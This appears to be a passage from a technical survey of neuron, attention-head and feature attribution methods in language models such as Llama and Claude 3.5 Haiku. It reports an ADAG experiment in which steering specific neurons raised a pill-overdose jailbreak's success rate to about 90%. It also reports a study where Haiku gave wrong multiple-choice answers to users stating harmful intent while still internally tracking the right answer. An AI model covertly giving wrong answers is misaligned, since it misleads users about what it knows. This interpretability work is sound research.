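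The same four researchers later automated the manual part in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Their method describes each neuron by two lists of numbers, one for how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and one for how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. An algorithm groups neurons that are similar on both lists, and language models write and score a description of each group. For the hand-picked groups in the Dallas example, a language model's descriptions of what activates a group scored about as well as an expert's (0.77 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect). Its descriptions of what the group does to the output scored better than the expert's (0.81 against 0.65).

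Silencing the group labelled "Dallas Texas", one of 64 automatic groups, lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most other groups had little effect when silenced alone.

ADAG also found neurons that influence a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. In the prompt, the user complains about "ridiculous" advice and asks which of five leftover pills to take next. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of its replies. Silencing 13 neurons that respond to "pills" raised that rate to 88%, though the share of incoherent replies also rose, from 5% to 21%. Doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous" raised the rate of harmful advice to 90%. This result is stronger than the Dallas one because nobody chose these neurons in advance.

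### What an edge between two neurons adds up

In the sentences about secretaries and cars, the neurons with high scores at the subject are mostly in the middle layers. One of them, neuron 4140 in layer 17, fires on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, most of the high-scoring neurons are in the final layers, including neuron 10537 in layer 29, which fires before forms of "be". Information about grammatical number must have moved from "secretaries" to "cars" somewhere between these two groups of layers.

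Arora and colleagues measure such connections with the same frozen gradients. They multiply the earlier neuron's activation by the rate at which the later neuron's activation changes with it. They then divide this by the later neuron's activation to get the share the earlier neuron supplied, and give the edge that share of the later neuron's contribution to the output. If neuron $u$ supplies 1 of neuron $v$'s activation of 4, and $v$ contributes 2 to the output, the edge from $u$ to $v$ gets a quarter of 2, or 0.5.

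Gradients from $u$ to $v$ normally include paths through other neurons in the layers between. Blocking the gradient at those MLP layers leaves only the direct effect, and this version worked best. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, about 100,000 direct edges were enough for over 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues describe this as 10% of the candidate edges, but it is 20% of their stated maximum of 500,000 candidates per prompt.

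The test is also a rather indirect check on the edges. It removes a neuron once pruning has cut all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, then ablates the removed neurons. It would not detect a badly wrong edge as long as the neurons at both ends had other edges.

"Direct" means that no other neuron lies on the route, but any number of heads may. With attention frozen, attention layer $k$ is a fixed linear map $A_k$ that acts on the residual streams of all positions at once. If the neurons are in layers $\ell$ and $n$, the edge is

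$$a_u\; r_v^\top \left[(I + A_n)\cdots(I + A_{\ell+2})(I + A_{\ell+1})\right]_{t,s} w_u,$$

where $w_u$ is what $u$ writes at source position $s$, and $r_v$ is the direction in which $v$ reads at destination position $t$ once the gate is frozen. The identity matrix $I$ stands for whatever passes a layer unchanged in the residual stream. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every single head between the neurons, one for every chain of two heads, and so on. Between layer 17 at "secretaries" and layer 29 at "cars", there are 384 single heads. There are also 270,336 chains of two, because the information can stop at any of four positions on the way.

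The edge's value is the sum of all these terms. In the earlier example with two heads and two neurons, it would be 5 for neuron A and −2 for neuron B in both splits. Letting the gradient through only one head at a time gives that head's share for single-head routes, so separating the heads would need no new theory.

A more serious omission is that freezing attention gives a score of zero to any neuron whose only effect is to change a query or a key. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs have the same omission. Arora and colleagues state in *ADAG* that they have not yet studied attention scores for MLP neurons.

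How much this matters depends on how heavily neurons rely on attention, and the ADAG experiments suggest that most rely on it heavily. The preceding eight tokens accounted well for what activated a neuron only in the first three layers of Llama. In later layers, a growing share of a neuron's activation came from tokens further back, whose information can reach the neuron only through attention.

### Scores from heads to neurons

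Other researchers have kept the heads separate and summed over the neurons at the source instead. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) did this for GPT-2 and Pythia. They selected neurons in the last layers that strongly promote one word and found the prompts that activated each neuron most. They then took the dot product of each earlier head's output with the neuron's input weights, which gives the head's contribution to the neuron's input before normalisation.

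One neuron can get its input from different heads in different contexts. In GPT-2 Large, a neuron that promotes "number" receives a strong input from one head in phrases like "debuted at number one" and from another in phrases like "passport number". When Neo and colleagues zeroed a head, the probability of the neuron's word fell more on prompts where that head had given the neuron a strong input than on others. The difference was statistically significant but small, perhaps because backup heads took over. They also had GPT-4 describe when each head was active, then use the description to predict the head's activity on new prompts. The predictions scored an average of 0.575 on GPT-2 Large, where guessing would score 0.5, so the descriptions were of little use for most heads.

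Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, apply a similar method to newer models with gated MLPs. They freeze normalisation and the gate values, then trace each head's output separately into the MLP neurons. They can also restrict a head's output to the part that comes from one source token, which gives a number for each combination of source position, head and neuron.

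Popovič and Färber tried to recognise which relation a sentence expresses, such as "child" or "crosses". With five relations to choose from and five examples of each, a simple classifier using Llama 3.1 8B's neuron activations was right 85.9% of the time. Splitting the same activations by head raised this to 90.0%. Neuron activations evidently mix information that the heads carry separately. But the heads' raw outputs did slightly better, at 91.1%, so tracing them into the neurons gained nothing for this task. Restricting the scores to the last token of the first-mentioned name reduced accuracy to 71.6%. They point out that their attributions explain the classifier's decisions, which may differ from the model's own computation.

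Head-to-neuron scores have the opposite gap to neuron-to-neuron edges, because they combine the contributions of the source neurons instead of those of the heads. In the two-head example, they would be 1 and 2 in both splits and would not show neuron B working against neuron A. Even both sets of scores together do not determine the split.

### Scoring heads and neurons together

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) puts heads and neurons into the same circuit. It learns a score for each component by training instead of computing it from a formula. At each step, the method picks a random number of components to keep and uses the current scores to blend every component's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt, so that low-scoring components mostly take the contrasting value. Training then adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Because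 the number kept changes at every step, the resulting ranking should work for circuits of any size.

One version scores every MLP neuron and every attention head at each token. This is stricter than the 200-neuron circuits because heads are also included only if they score highly enough. The heads recompute their attention weights from the blended activations instead of keeping them fixed, so a neuron that matters only because it affects where a head attends can get a high score.

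For this and every other choice of components, the learned ranking had the best average faithfulness across circuit sizes. On a second measure, which rewards small circuits that still give the right answer, it was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind. A circuit can have a larger logit gap than the full model, which raises its average faithfulness, a weakness of the measure that Arora and colleagues discuss. This helps explain their method's score of 5.6 on a public benchmark, where the runner-up scored 1.95 and a circuit that only matched the full model would score about 1.

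In a separate comparison of whole heads and whole MLP layers, the weaker gradient methods largely agreed with the learned ranking on heads but not on MLP layers. Stronger methods, including one that uses relevance rules related to RelP's, agreed with the learned ranking on MLP layers. If the disagreement extends to individual neurons, checking a simple gradient's ranking by intervention matters more for neurons than for heads.

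It ranks some of the same heads highly across tasks, for instance head 13 in layer 15 and head 21 in layer 16 of Llama for addition, subtraction and calculations with months. But it scores each head and each neuron separately, so the ranking can show that a head and a neuron both matter without showing that the head reads that neuron's output.

### The case for neurons, and the reply

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers should get as much as they can from neurons before turning to learned features. Whatever a sparse autoencoder or transcoder fails to reproduce must be included in the circuit as a component that nobody can interpret. Learned features can also split one concept into several, or lose part of a concept to another feature. Because they have to be trained, using them to follow a model through its own training takes a lot of compute. Unlike head coordinates, each neuron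 also has its own nonlinearity, which encourages meaningful quantities to align with individual neurons.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) raises the usual objection that neurons often mix unrelated concepts. The agreement experiments don't answer this objection, because they show that a small number of neurons is enough, not that each one has a clear meaning. Some neurons clearly don't have one. One of the most important neurons in the secretaries circuit fires positively at the end of English phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and negatively on plural verbs and nouns in other languages. A neuron in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'".

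Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so ADAG groups them automatically. Grouping may help because a neuron with several unrelated uses often serves only one of them on a particular set of prompts. A description that holds for questions about state capitals may be wrong for other prompts, whereas advocates of learned features hope for units that mean the same thing on all prompts.

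The comparison between neuron-based and feature-based graphs is still incomplete. Arora and colleagues object that when Ameisen and colleagues introduced their feature-based graphs, they didn't test the same tracing algorithm with neurons in place of features. Ameisen and colleagues reported only a version that selected neurons by how strongly they fired, which is a cruder criterion than attribution.

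## Splitting a connection by head and by feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Like the neuron graphs for Llama, Ameisen and colleagues' feature graphs don't show which heads carried an edge or why those heads attended where they did. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a strong edge from "Sally" features on the word "Sally" straight to the prediction "Sally", which shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because the word appeared earlier. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this might be a step backward, since earlier methods could explain how induction heads in a two-layer model choose where to attend.

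The gap can also make a word look unimportant. A small research model at Anthropic completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and in the graph the word "National" had little influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affected where heads attended, which the graph can't represent.

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues addressed both parts of the gap with two calculations. Head loadings divide an edge among the heads that carried it, and QK attributions divide a head's attention score among pairs of features.

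### Dividing an edge among heads

Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer. Take a source feature at position $p_s$ in one layer and a target feature at position $p_t$ in the next. The source can influence the target through an attention head, through the MLP layer, or by simply staying in the residual stream, and the last two are possible only when the positions are the same. The attention part is

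$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t\, \left(v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s\right)\, \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t).$$

The sum runs over the heads of one layer, and each term is the loading of one head. Its factors are:

- $a_s$, the activation of the source feature.
- $v_s$, the direction that stands for this feature in the residual stream.
- $O_h V_h$, the head's OV circuit, written $W_O W_V$ earlier. It turns $v_s$ into what the head would write if it attended fully to the source.
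- $v_t$, the direction of the target feature. The dot product measures how far the head's output points that way, and it can be negative.
- $\text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$, the head's attention weight from the target position to the source position.
- $a_t$, the activation of the target feature. It is the same for every head, so it doesn't affect how the heads compare on one edge, but it gives more weight to edges that lead to strongly active features.

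Suppose the activations are 4 and 5. Head 1 has a dot product of 0.1 and an attention weight of 0.9, so its loading is 4 × 5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8. Head 2 has a dot product of 0.3 but an attention weight of 0.1, which gives a loading of 0.6. Head 1 accounts for three-quarters of the edge. If its dot product were 0.01, it would account for less than a quarter, although its attention weight would still be nine times head 2's.

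This product differs from the one given earlier for two MLP neurons and one head only at the target end. A neuron's input direction comes from the model's own weights. A sparse autoencoder also has input weights, but Kamath and colleagues ignore them because they are only a tool for working out which features are active. A head loading therefore measures how much the head's output resembles the target feature, which is not quite the same as how much it raises the feature's activation.

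### Why the two features must be in adjacent layers

The formula is simple because only one attention layer lies between the two features. The transcoder features in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs can be many layers apart, and information can pass between them through one head or a chain of several. Llama has 12 attention layers between an MLP neuron in layer 17 and one in layer 29. In each of them, information can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of 32 heads, which makes 33¹² routes, or about 1.7 billion billion, before counting the different positions the information could pass through on the way.

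A single backward pass gives the sum over all these routes, which is why the graphs are affordable. Listing the terms is what becomes infeasible. Kamath and colleagues mention that a search algorithm might find the important routes, but they chose to avoid the problem by "checkpointing". They place features after every attention layer, so that every edge crosses just one layer of heads. They tried three ways of doing this:

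- Replace each attention layer with a multitoken transcoder, a trained substitute whose features travel along fixed mixtures of the layer's heads.
- Train a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer's output and add its features to the graph.
- Train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and connect features only between adjacent layers.

They adopted the residual-stream version because the reconstruction errors of the other two build up across layers until uninterpretable error terms dominate the graph. The same group had already reported on the attention-output version in *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues). That version's features made graphs somewhat easier to read, but they often resembled features already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

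The drawback of using residual-stream features is that an edge through an MLP layer has to pass through the model's actual neurons. Its attribution is then a gradient, which is accurate for small changes to one prompt, but Kamath and colleagues warn that it may be hard to interpret or may not carry over to other prompts. With transcoders, the influence of one feature on the next is linear once attention is frozen, because a transcoder replaces the MLP layer, including its nonlinearity.

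Using residual-stream features also makes it harder to find the neurons involved, because each feature is a direction in the running sum, whichever heads and neurons produced it. A head loading can show that head 1 moved a "Sally" feature, but finding the neurons that wrote that feature requires tracing further back through the MLP layers whose attributions are now approximate.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs

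Head loadings narrow the search to a few heads. To explain why such a head attended where it did, Kamath and colleagues first write the residual stream at the destination $t$ in terms of features:

$$x_t = b + \sum_i a_i v_i + e_t.$$

Here $b$ is the autoencoder's bias, a constant vector, and $e_t$ is the error, meaning whatever the features fail to reproduce. The source position has an expansion of the same form. Substituting both into the attention score gives

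$$\text{score}(t,s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \left(b + \sum_i a_i v_i + e_t\right)^{\!\top} W_Q^\top W_K \left(b + \sum_j a'_j v_j + e_s\right).$$

Each bracket has three parts, so multiplying out produces nine kinds of term. The most informative kind pairs a feature at the destination with a feature at the source, and is proportional to $a_i a'_j \, v_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K v_j$. A positive term increases the head's attention to the source, and a negative one decreases it. A term that pairs the destination's bias with a source feature represents the head's tendency to attend to that feature whatever the destination token is. An analyst can compute the size of a term that includes an error, but cannot describe what the term represents. The terms sum exactly to the score, provided that the analyst treats the scaling factor in any normalisation step as a constant.

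With 1,000 active units on each side, the table of pairs has 1,000,000 terms for one head at one pair of positions, and a 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions. Feature dictionaries can be sparser. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token, which would give around 10,000 terms instead of 1,000,000. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the descriptions of the largest. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* trains a mask over the pairs, reasoning that most of them only add noise to the score and hardly affect the weights after the softmax.

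Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already used the same expansion on GPT-2 small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They examined the induction head that helps the model predict the "M" in the second "WebM" of a sentence where the word occurs twice. The largest terms in that head's score paired a "Web" feature at the destination with a "the previous token was Web" feature at the source.

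They also compared two versions of the indirect object task that both have the answer "Mary", one beginning "When Mary and John" and the other "When John and Mary". Both circuits involved the same attention heads but completely different features. The heads located the name through a feature for a name that follows "and" when "Mary" came second, and through a feature for the likely main topic of the text when it came first. Ge and colleagues call their interpretation non-rigorous, and it concerns single examples. If it is right, a circuit diagram of heads alone would not distinguish these two ways of finding a name.

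### The same expansion with neurons

The algebra doesn't require learned features. The residual stream is also an exact sum of embeddings, head outputs and MLP neuron outputs (plus constant biases), so an analyst could put that sum into the brackets instead. Each term would then pair two actual components of the model.

This would remove the error terms, because the components reproduce the residual stream exactly. It would also make the table much larger. A Llama head with 16 MLP layers before it receives the outputs of 229,376 neurons at each position, which makes about 53 billion pairs. The analyst could shorten the list by first computing each neuron's total, which takes only one dot product between what that neuron adds to the query and the whole key. Keeping the 1,000 neurons with the largest totals on each side would bring the table back to a million terms. However, this could drop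 a neuron whose large positive and negative terms nearly cancel.

A table of neurons would also need to treat the outputs of earlier heads separately. An attention head brings the information that the previous word was "Aunt" to the "Sally" token, so the table would attribute it to that head's output and not to any neuron at the "Sally" position. The analyst would have to follow the head's OV circuit back to the neurons at "Aunt". A single residual-stream feature represents this information, whichever component wrote it.

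The terms would also be harder to interpret, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Arora and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred neurons can be enough for one task, but those results concern what neurons contribute to outputs with attention frozen. They don't show that a short list of neuron pairs would account for an attention score.

### Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary Sue

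Kamath and colleagues started with the induction example, where the textbook account made a clear prediction. They traced the features that predict "Sally" at the second "Aunt" and found that a small set of heads connected them to the first "Sally". The scores of these heads combined a general preference for names with a more specific preference for the names of aunts and uncles.

The "Name of Aunt/Uncle" feature on "Sally" must have come from the word before. Nearly all the strong edges between the first "Aunt" and "Sally" ran through one subset of heads. Most of these heads' attention scores came from pairing "first name" features at "Sally" with features for a title that precedes a name, which are active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr." So these heads attend to the previous token at least partly because of what that token is, whereas the textbook previous-token head attends one place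 back whatever the token.

To test the account, they chose the heads with high loadings on the connection and scaled down the "Name of Aunt/Uncle" features on "Sally", but only for computing these heads' keys. The values were unchanged, so the heads could still have copied the name if they had attended to it. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention is frozen, such steering experiments confirm a direct edge almost automatically, because the edge is computed from the same linear weights that carry the effect of steering. Similarly, the attention score here has to fall if one of its large positive terms shrinks. The change in the model's answer is more informative, because the softmax and all the later layers come between the score and the answer.

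A longer prompt showed that one attention score can have several independent causes. The text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". In the relevant heads, "Mary" features at the destination interacted with features for "the token after Mary" at the source. Separately, "Name of Aunt/Uncle" features at the two positions interacted with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "Name of Aunt/Uncle", were weak.

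With invented numbers, the table of pairs looks like this:

| | Source: token after "Mary" | Source: name of aunt or uncle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination: "Mary" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Destination: name of aunt or uncle | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 5 |

A table with 1.8 and 1.2 in the top row and 1.2 and 0.8 in the bottom row has the same totals, but the head would then have a single mixed preference. Removing the "Mary" feature at the destination and the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at the source would reduce the score from 5 to 0 if there were two separate causes, but only to 1.2 if the preference were mixed. The totals for each feature can't distinguish these cases, just as the totals for heads and for neurons couldn't determine which head carried which neuron. Kamath and colleagues add that even two causes are a dramatic oversimplification, and that they saw several others,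 including a general bias of these heads towards names.

### Self-repair

The "Sally" experiment required steering many heads, roughly 3–10% of all the heads in the model. Kamath and colleagues suspect that the cause is the "hydra" effect, a form of self-repair in which a later head starts attending to a token when an earlier head stops. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't steering, they got the same result by steering fewer than half as many heads.

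This is good evidence for compensation. The steering was the same in both conditions, which differed only in whether the other heads could react, so their reactions must on balance have undone part of the steering's effect. Kamath and colleagues leave a closer study for future work, so it is unclear which heads take over, or whether they do so through the same feature interactions.

A head loading measures how much of a connection a head carried in the unmodified model. It doesn't predict the effect of removing that head. If a head carries 30% of a connection and a later head makes up for most of the loss, removing the first head will have a small effect, as with the name movers in GPT-2 small, even though the 30% was correct. Ge and colleagues prefer to score circuits without ablation for this reason, although the resulting score doesn't measure how the model would respond to a change.

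### From "small" to "large"

Given a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", Haiku answers "grand". The earlier graph contained edges from features for "small" to features for "large". The researchers suspected that "opposite" heads made the conversion but couldn't check. Head loadings showed that only a limited set of heads carried these edges. Inhibiting the "opposite" features in these heads' queries made the model much less likely to answer "large", and it began to give "petit" and near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

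### Choosing the right option

Answering a multiple-choice question depends almost entirely on where the heads attend. When Haiku is asked what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, it answers "B". The frozen-attention graph traced this answer to the letter B and the tokens near it, which doesn't explain why the model didn't choose A or C.

The heads that carried these edges attend to "correct answer" features on the option's tokens. Part of this attraction comes from the destination's bias term, so it is present on any text. It becomes stronger when features at the destination indicate that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by reducing the "correct answer" features on option B in the heads' keys, then also injecting them into option A or C, and they report that the results support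 it.

A November 2025 follow-up by Anthropic researchers expanded the test from one question to 129, each with two options. Haiku answered all of them correctly. When the prompt first stated that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The base model, which had no assistant training, still answered every question correctly.

The researchers checked whether Haiku had lost track of the answer, and in 93% of cases the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. But the heads that normally select the answer no longer reliably attended to the right option. Their attention scores now had a negative term as well as the usual positive one. The negative term paired features for harmful phrases at the source position with a feature at the destination position that is active when the model declines a request and offers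 an alternative.

In one typical head, this pair's interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs. The refusal feature hardly interacted with the "correct answer" feature, so it lowered the correct option's score by some route other than canceling the model's knowledge of the answer. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, and suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked as well.

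Interventions on the key side gave less consistent results. Reducing the harm feature on the correct option didn't reliably restore the right answer, but increasing it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers offer several explanations, including that other harm-related features take part and that the dictionary's error terms also interact with the refusal feature. This experiment is the strongest support for QK attribution so far, because it covers a whole dataset and because the harmful effect came from a negative term, which an analyst looking only for what attracted the heads would have missed.

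Other models may work differently. *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* examines Llama 3 models with prompts that put either the question or the options first. If the options come first, the tokens of the correct option can't carry a "correct answer" mark, because a position can't use text that comes after it. A model that can handle this format therefore needs another mechanism. The post's author acknowledges that models may still use such a feature in specific cases, and analysed only the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer, which could miss a circuit that works indirectly. The conflict with the Haiku result is limited, because Kamath and colleagues put the question first.

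### Same features, different heads

The clearest argument for head loadings came from a yes-or-no question. Haiku says "Yes" when asked to confirm that a banana is yellow, and "No" when the prompt has "red" instead. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the prompt, as they had expected.

The answer "Yes" traced back to a feature for plausible properties, and "No" to one for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from the word "banana". This input came from broadly similar features in the two prompts, many of them active on nouns in general, and their differences didn't explain why one prompt activated the "plausible" feature and the other the "discordant" one. An edge summed over heads would connect "banana" to either feature without explaining why that feature was active.

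Different heads carried the edge in the two cases. Kamath and colleagues call those in the yellow case concordance heads and those in the red case discordance heads. In both groups, the attention score depended on the colour at the destination and the banana at the source. Yellow with banana raised the score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads, and red with banana did the reverse. Information about the match therefore entered through the QK circuit. In the heads that attended to "banana", the OV circuit then turned a generic noun feature into "plausible" for concordance heads or "discordant" for discordance heads.

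To test this, they suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of both groups, without changing the text. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also change the answer. Concordance heads had to be scaled more strongly to turn "No" into "Yes" than discordance heads did to turn "Yes" into "No". Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one mismatch may be enough to reject it.

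The same heads seem to check sums. Haiku confirms that 18 + 5 = 23 and rejects 18 + 6 = 23. At "23", a feature for numbers that go up in steps of 5 interacted with the "5" or "6" in the sum. With 5, the effect was positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads, and with 6 the signs reversed. The model seems to have checked one property that the right answer must have, and again there was no clear sign that it first computed the correct total.

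The heads' weights fit this account. The matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ has mostly positive eigenvalues in the concordance heads and mostly negative ones in the discordance heads. Roughly, positive eigenvalues raise the attention score between similar vectors, and negative ones lower it. This evidence doesn't depend on the feature dictionary, but the pattern is only a tendency, and Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion about the heads preliminary.

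### What the pairs leave out

QK attribution explains one source's score, but the softmax weighs that score against those of all the other sources. The method can be applied to every position, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the competitors that matter. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a simple example in *HeadVis*. A head could attend to A when A is present and to B otherwise, just by scoring A's keys higher. The score for B alone would not show that B is the second choice.

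Kamath and colleagues also ignored position. Their method attributes the score to features and has no term for the distance between tokens. If a text mentions two aunts with different names, the "Sally" token should attend to the nearest title, but both titles have similar features. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, found that heads differ in how they make this kind of choice. When a token had occurred several times before, the induction heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, used different strategies to choose among the tokens that had followed it, and the strategies depended on context.

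In the question about the war, the "correct answer" feature seemed to combine a feature on the option itself, "1945, in the context of the end of the Second World War", with features in the question that represent the end of the war. Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace the mechanism further because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. So they explained why the heads attended to the marked option, but only partly how that option came to be marked.

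The evidence also comes mostly from prompts that the researchers picked and interpreted by hand. They give no figure for how much of a typical head's score the readable features explain, or for how often the largest terms correctly predict the effects of steering. They label each head by its role in the prompt being studied, and say they don't expect it to play only that role on other text.

### The same heads on other text

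Luger and colleagues tested that expectation with a tool that shows how a head behaves across a large and varied set of texts. The tool can also compute QK attributions for any pair of tokens, using a dictionary of 10 million features. They re-examined some of the heads in Haiku that earlier studies had labelled based on a single task.

One was an early-layer head that helps the model keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also connects the pieces of long words that the tokenizer has split, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of a year. In 1776, for example, which Haiku receives as "1" and "776", it attends from the second piece to the first. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, and Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the behaviours are unrelated.

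QK attributions for individual years paired "the current token is 1" with the three digits that followed, which suggests a rule that covers every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The attributions were correct for each example but did not show this boundary.

The head that selects multiple-choice answers gave a different result. The texts on which it was most active included sentiment classification and dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. In each case, the head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it, much like an induction head. The features differed between kinds of text. For instance, the "about to answer a multiple-choice question" feature never appeared together with the key feature used in sentiment classification. Yet the head's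 key matrix mapped several "this is the relevant content" features close together, although they were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has one general function, but they aren't fully convinced because they have only a loose description and a handful of examples. The label "answer selection" accurately described one use of that function but gave little idea of its range.

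When deciding what counts as a unit, it matters that a head can write unrelated results in different directions, while an MLP neuron writes in only one. If a neuron has several meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. Later layers can separate a head's results using that head alone, so a head with three jobs doesn't need to share any of them with other heads.

Induction heads in later layers also matched tokens that were not identical. In a rhyming text, one of them attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main destination feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main source feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would. All of the flexibility was in the QK circuit, so analyzing only what the head moved would have shown nothing unusual.

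A fourth head, which mostly attends between place names, was the hardest to interpret. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences of the form "… are all cities in …", each with four cities from the country and one from elsewhere. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. People who guessed from a few examples would probably have concluded instead that the head links related places. The head's query for a country pointed away from the keys of that country's cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47 (−1 means opposite directions), and was unrelated to the keys of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities were slightly similar, at 0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the relationship.

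On ordinary text, this rule explained only some of the head's behaviour. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. This looks like noise in the attention table alone. In the QK attribution, the largest term paired an "Ivory Coast" feature with a "Zambia" feature on the word "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08, while replacing it with other African countries gave a median weight of 0.27.

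That did not explain how a word like "a" had acquired a feature for Zambia. Luger and colleagues looked for heads that connected "a" to the only earlier word related to the country, "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They found one in an earlier layer, and its OV circuit wrote exactly the features that the later head's keys read.

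## How the softmax complicates attribution to neurons

A neuron that adds 3 to an attention score can change the head's output a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the scores of the other positions. QK attribution stops before the softmax, and frozen-attention methods skip it. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) instead propagates credit back through the softmax to the queries and keys, and then to individual neurons.

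The method starts with the direction that raises the logit of the token being explained and works backwards one layer at a time. At each layer and position, it adjusts this direction to include the effects of all later layers. The result is called the effective target. A neuron's score is the dot product of the vector it wrote with the effective target at that point. Scoring every head and every neuron takes only one forward pass and one backward pass, with no contrasting prompt.

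In the MLP layers, the method uses the same half rule as the neuron circuits for Llama. In an attention head, half the credit goes through the values, a quarter through the queries, and a quarter through the keys.

### What a change in one score does to the output

Take one head at one destination. Let $z_j$ be its score for source position $j$, $\alpha_j$ the attention weight, $v_j = W_V x_j$ the value vector, and $d$ the effective target at the head's output. The number $u_j = v_j \cdot W_O^\top d$ is what the head would contribute to the answer if it attended only to position $j$. Its actual contribution is the weighted average

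$$S = \sum_k \alpha_k u_k.$$

Raising $z_j$ slightly increases $\alpha_j$ at the rate $\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)$ and decreases every other weight $\alpha_k$ at the rate $\alpha_j\alpha_k$. Adding up these effects gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_j} = \alpha_j u_j - \alpha_j \sum_k \alpha_k u_k = \alpha_j\,(v_j - \bar v)\cdot W_O^\top d,$$

where $\bar v = \sum_k \alpha_k v_k$ is the weighted mean of the values. A score matters, then, if its position already has some weight and holds something better or worse than what the head collects on average.

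To calculate how much a neuron influenced where the head attends, Jantsch and colleagues multiply this sensitivity by what the neuron added to the score, and sum over the scores it affected. A neuron at a source position affects that position's score through the key, while a neuron at the destination affects all of the scores through the query.

Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the first position holds useful information, so its $u$ is 1 and the others are 0. The sensitivities are then 0.22, −0.16 and −0.06. A neuron can help the answer by raising the first score. It can also help by lowering the second, even if it wrote nothing at the useful position. But a neuron at the destination that adds the same amount to all three scores gets no credit, because the sensitivities always sum to zero. Zero credit is correct for changes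 of any size, since adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged.

The QK attributions for the useful position would include a positive term for that last neuron. UNPACK could also credit the neuron, because its rule divides the query's share according to how much each component added to the score.

### When a head has already made its choice

The derivative describes the effect of small changes, and the softmax is often nearly flat where the model operates. Suppose a head gives two positions weights of 0.99 and 0.01, so their scores differ by about 4.6. The output is 1 under full attention to the first position and 0 under full attention to the second, so here it is 0.99. The derivative with respect to the first score is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and multiplying it by the gap of 4.6 gives the gap an attribution of about 0.045. But removing the gap would make the weights equal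 and reduce the output to 0.5, a loss of 0.49, which is almost eleven times the gradient estimate.

This is called saturation, and it affects the heads whose attention is most concentrated. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of it in the open model Pythia-12B. Many of the queries and keys that gradients wrongly ranked as unimportant changed the attention weights considerably when replaced.

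The derivative can also vanish when no position dominates. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, rewrite it as a sum of differences between pairs of positions:

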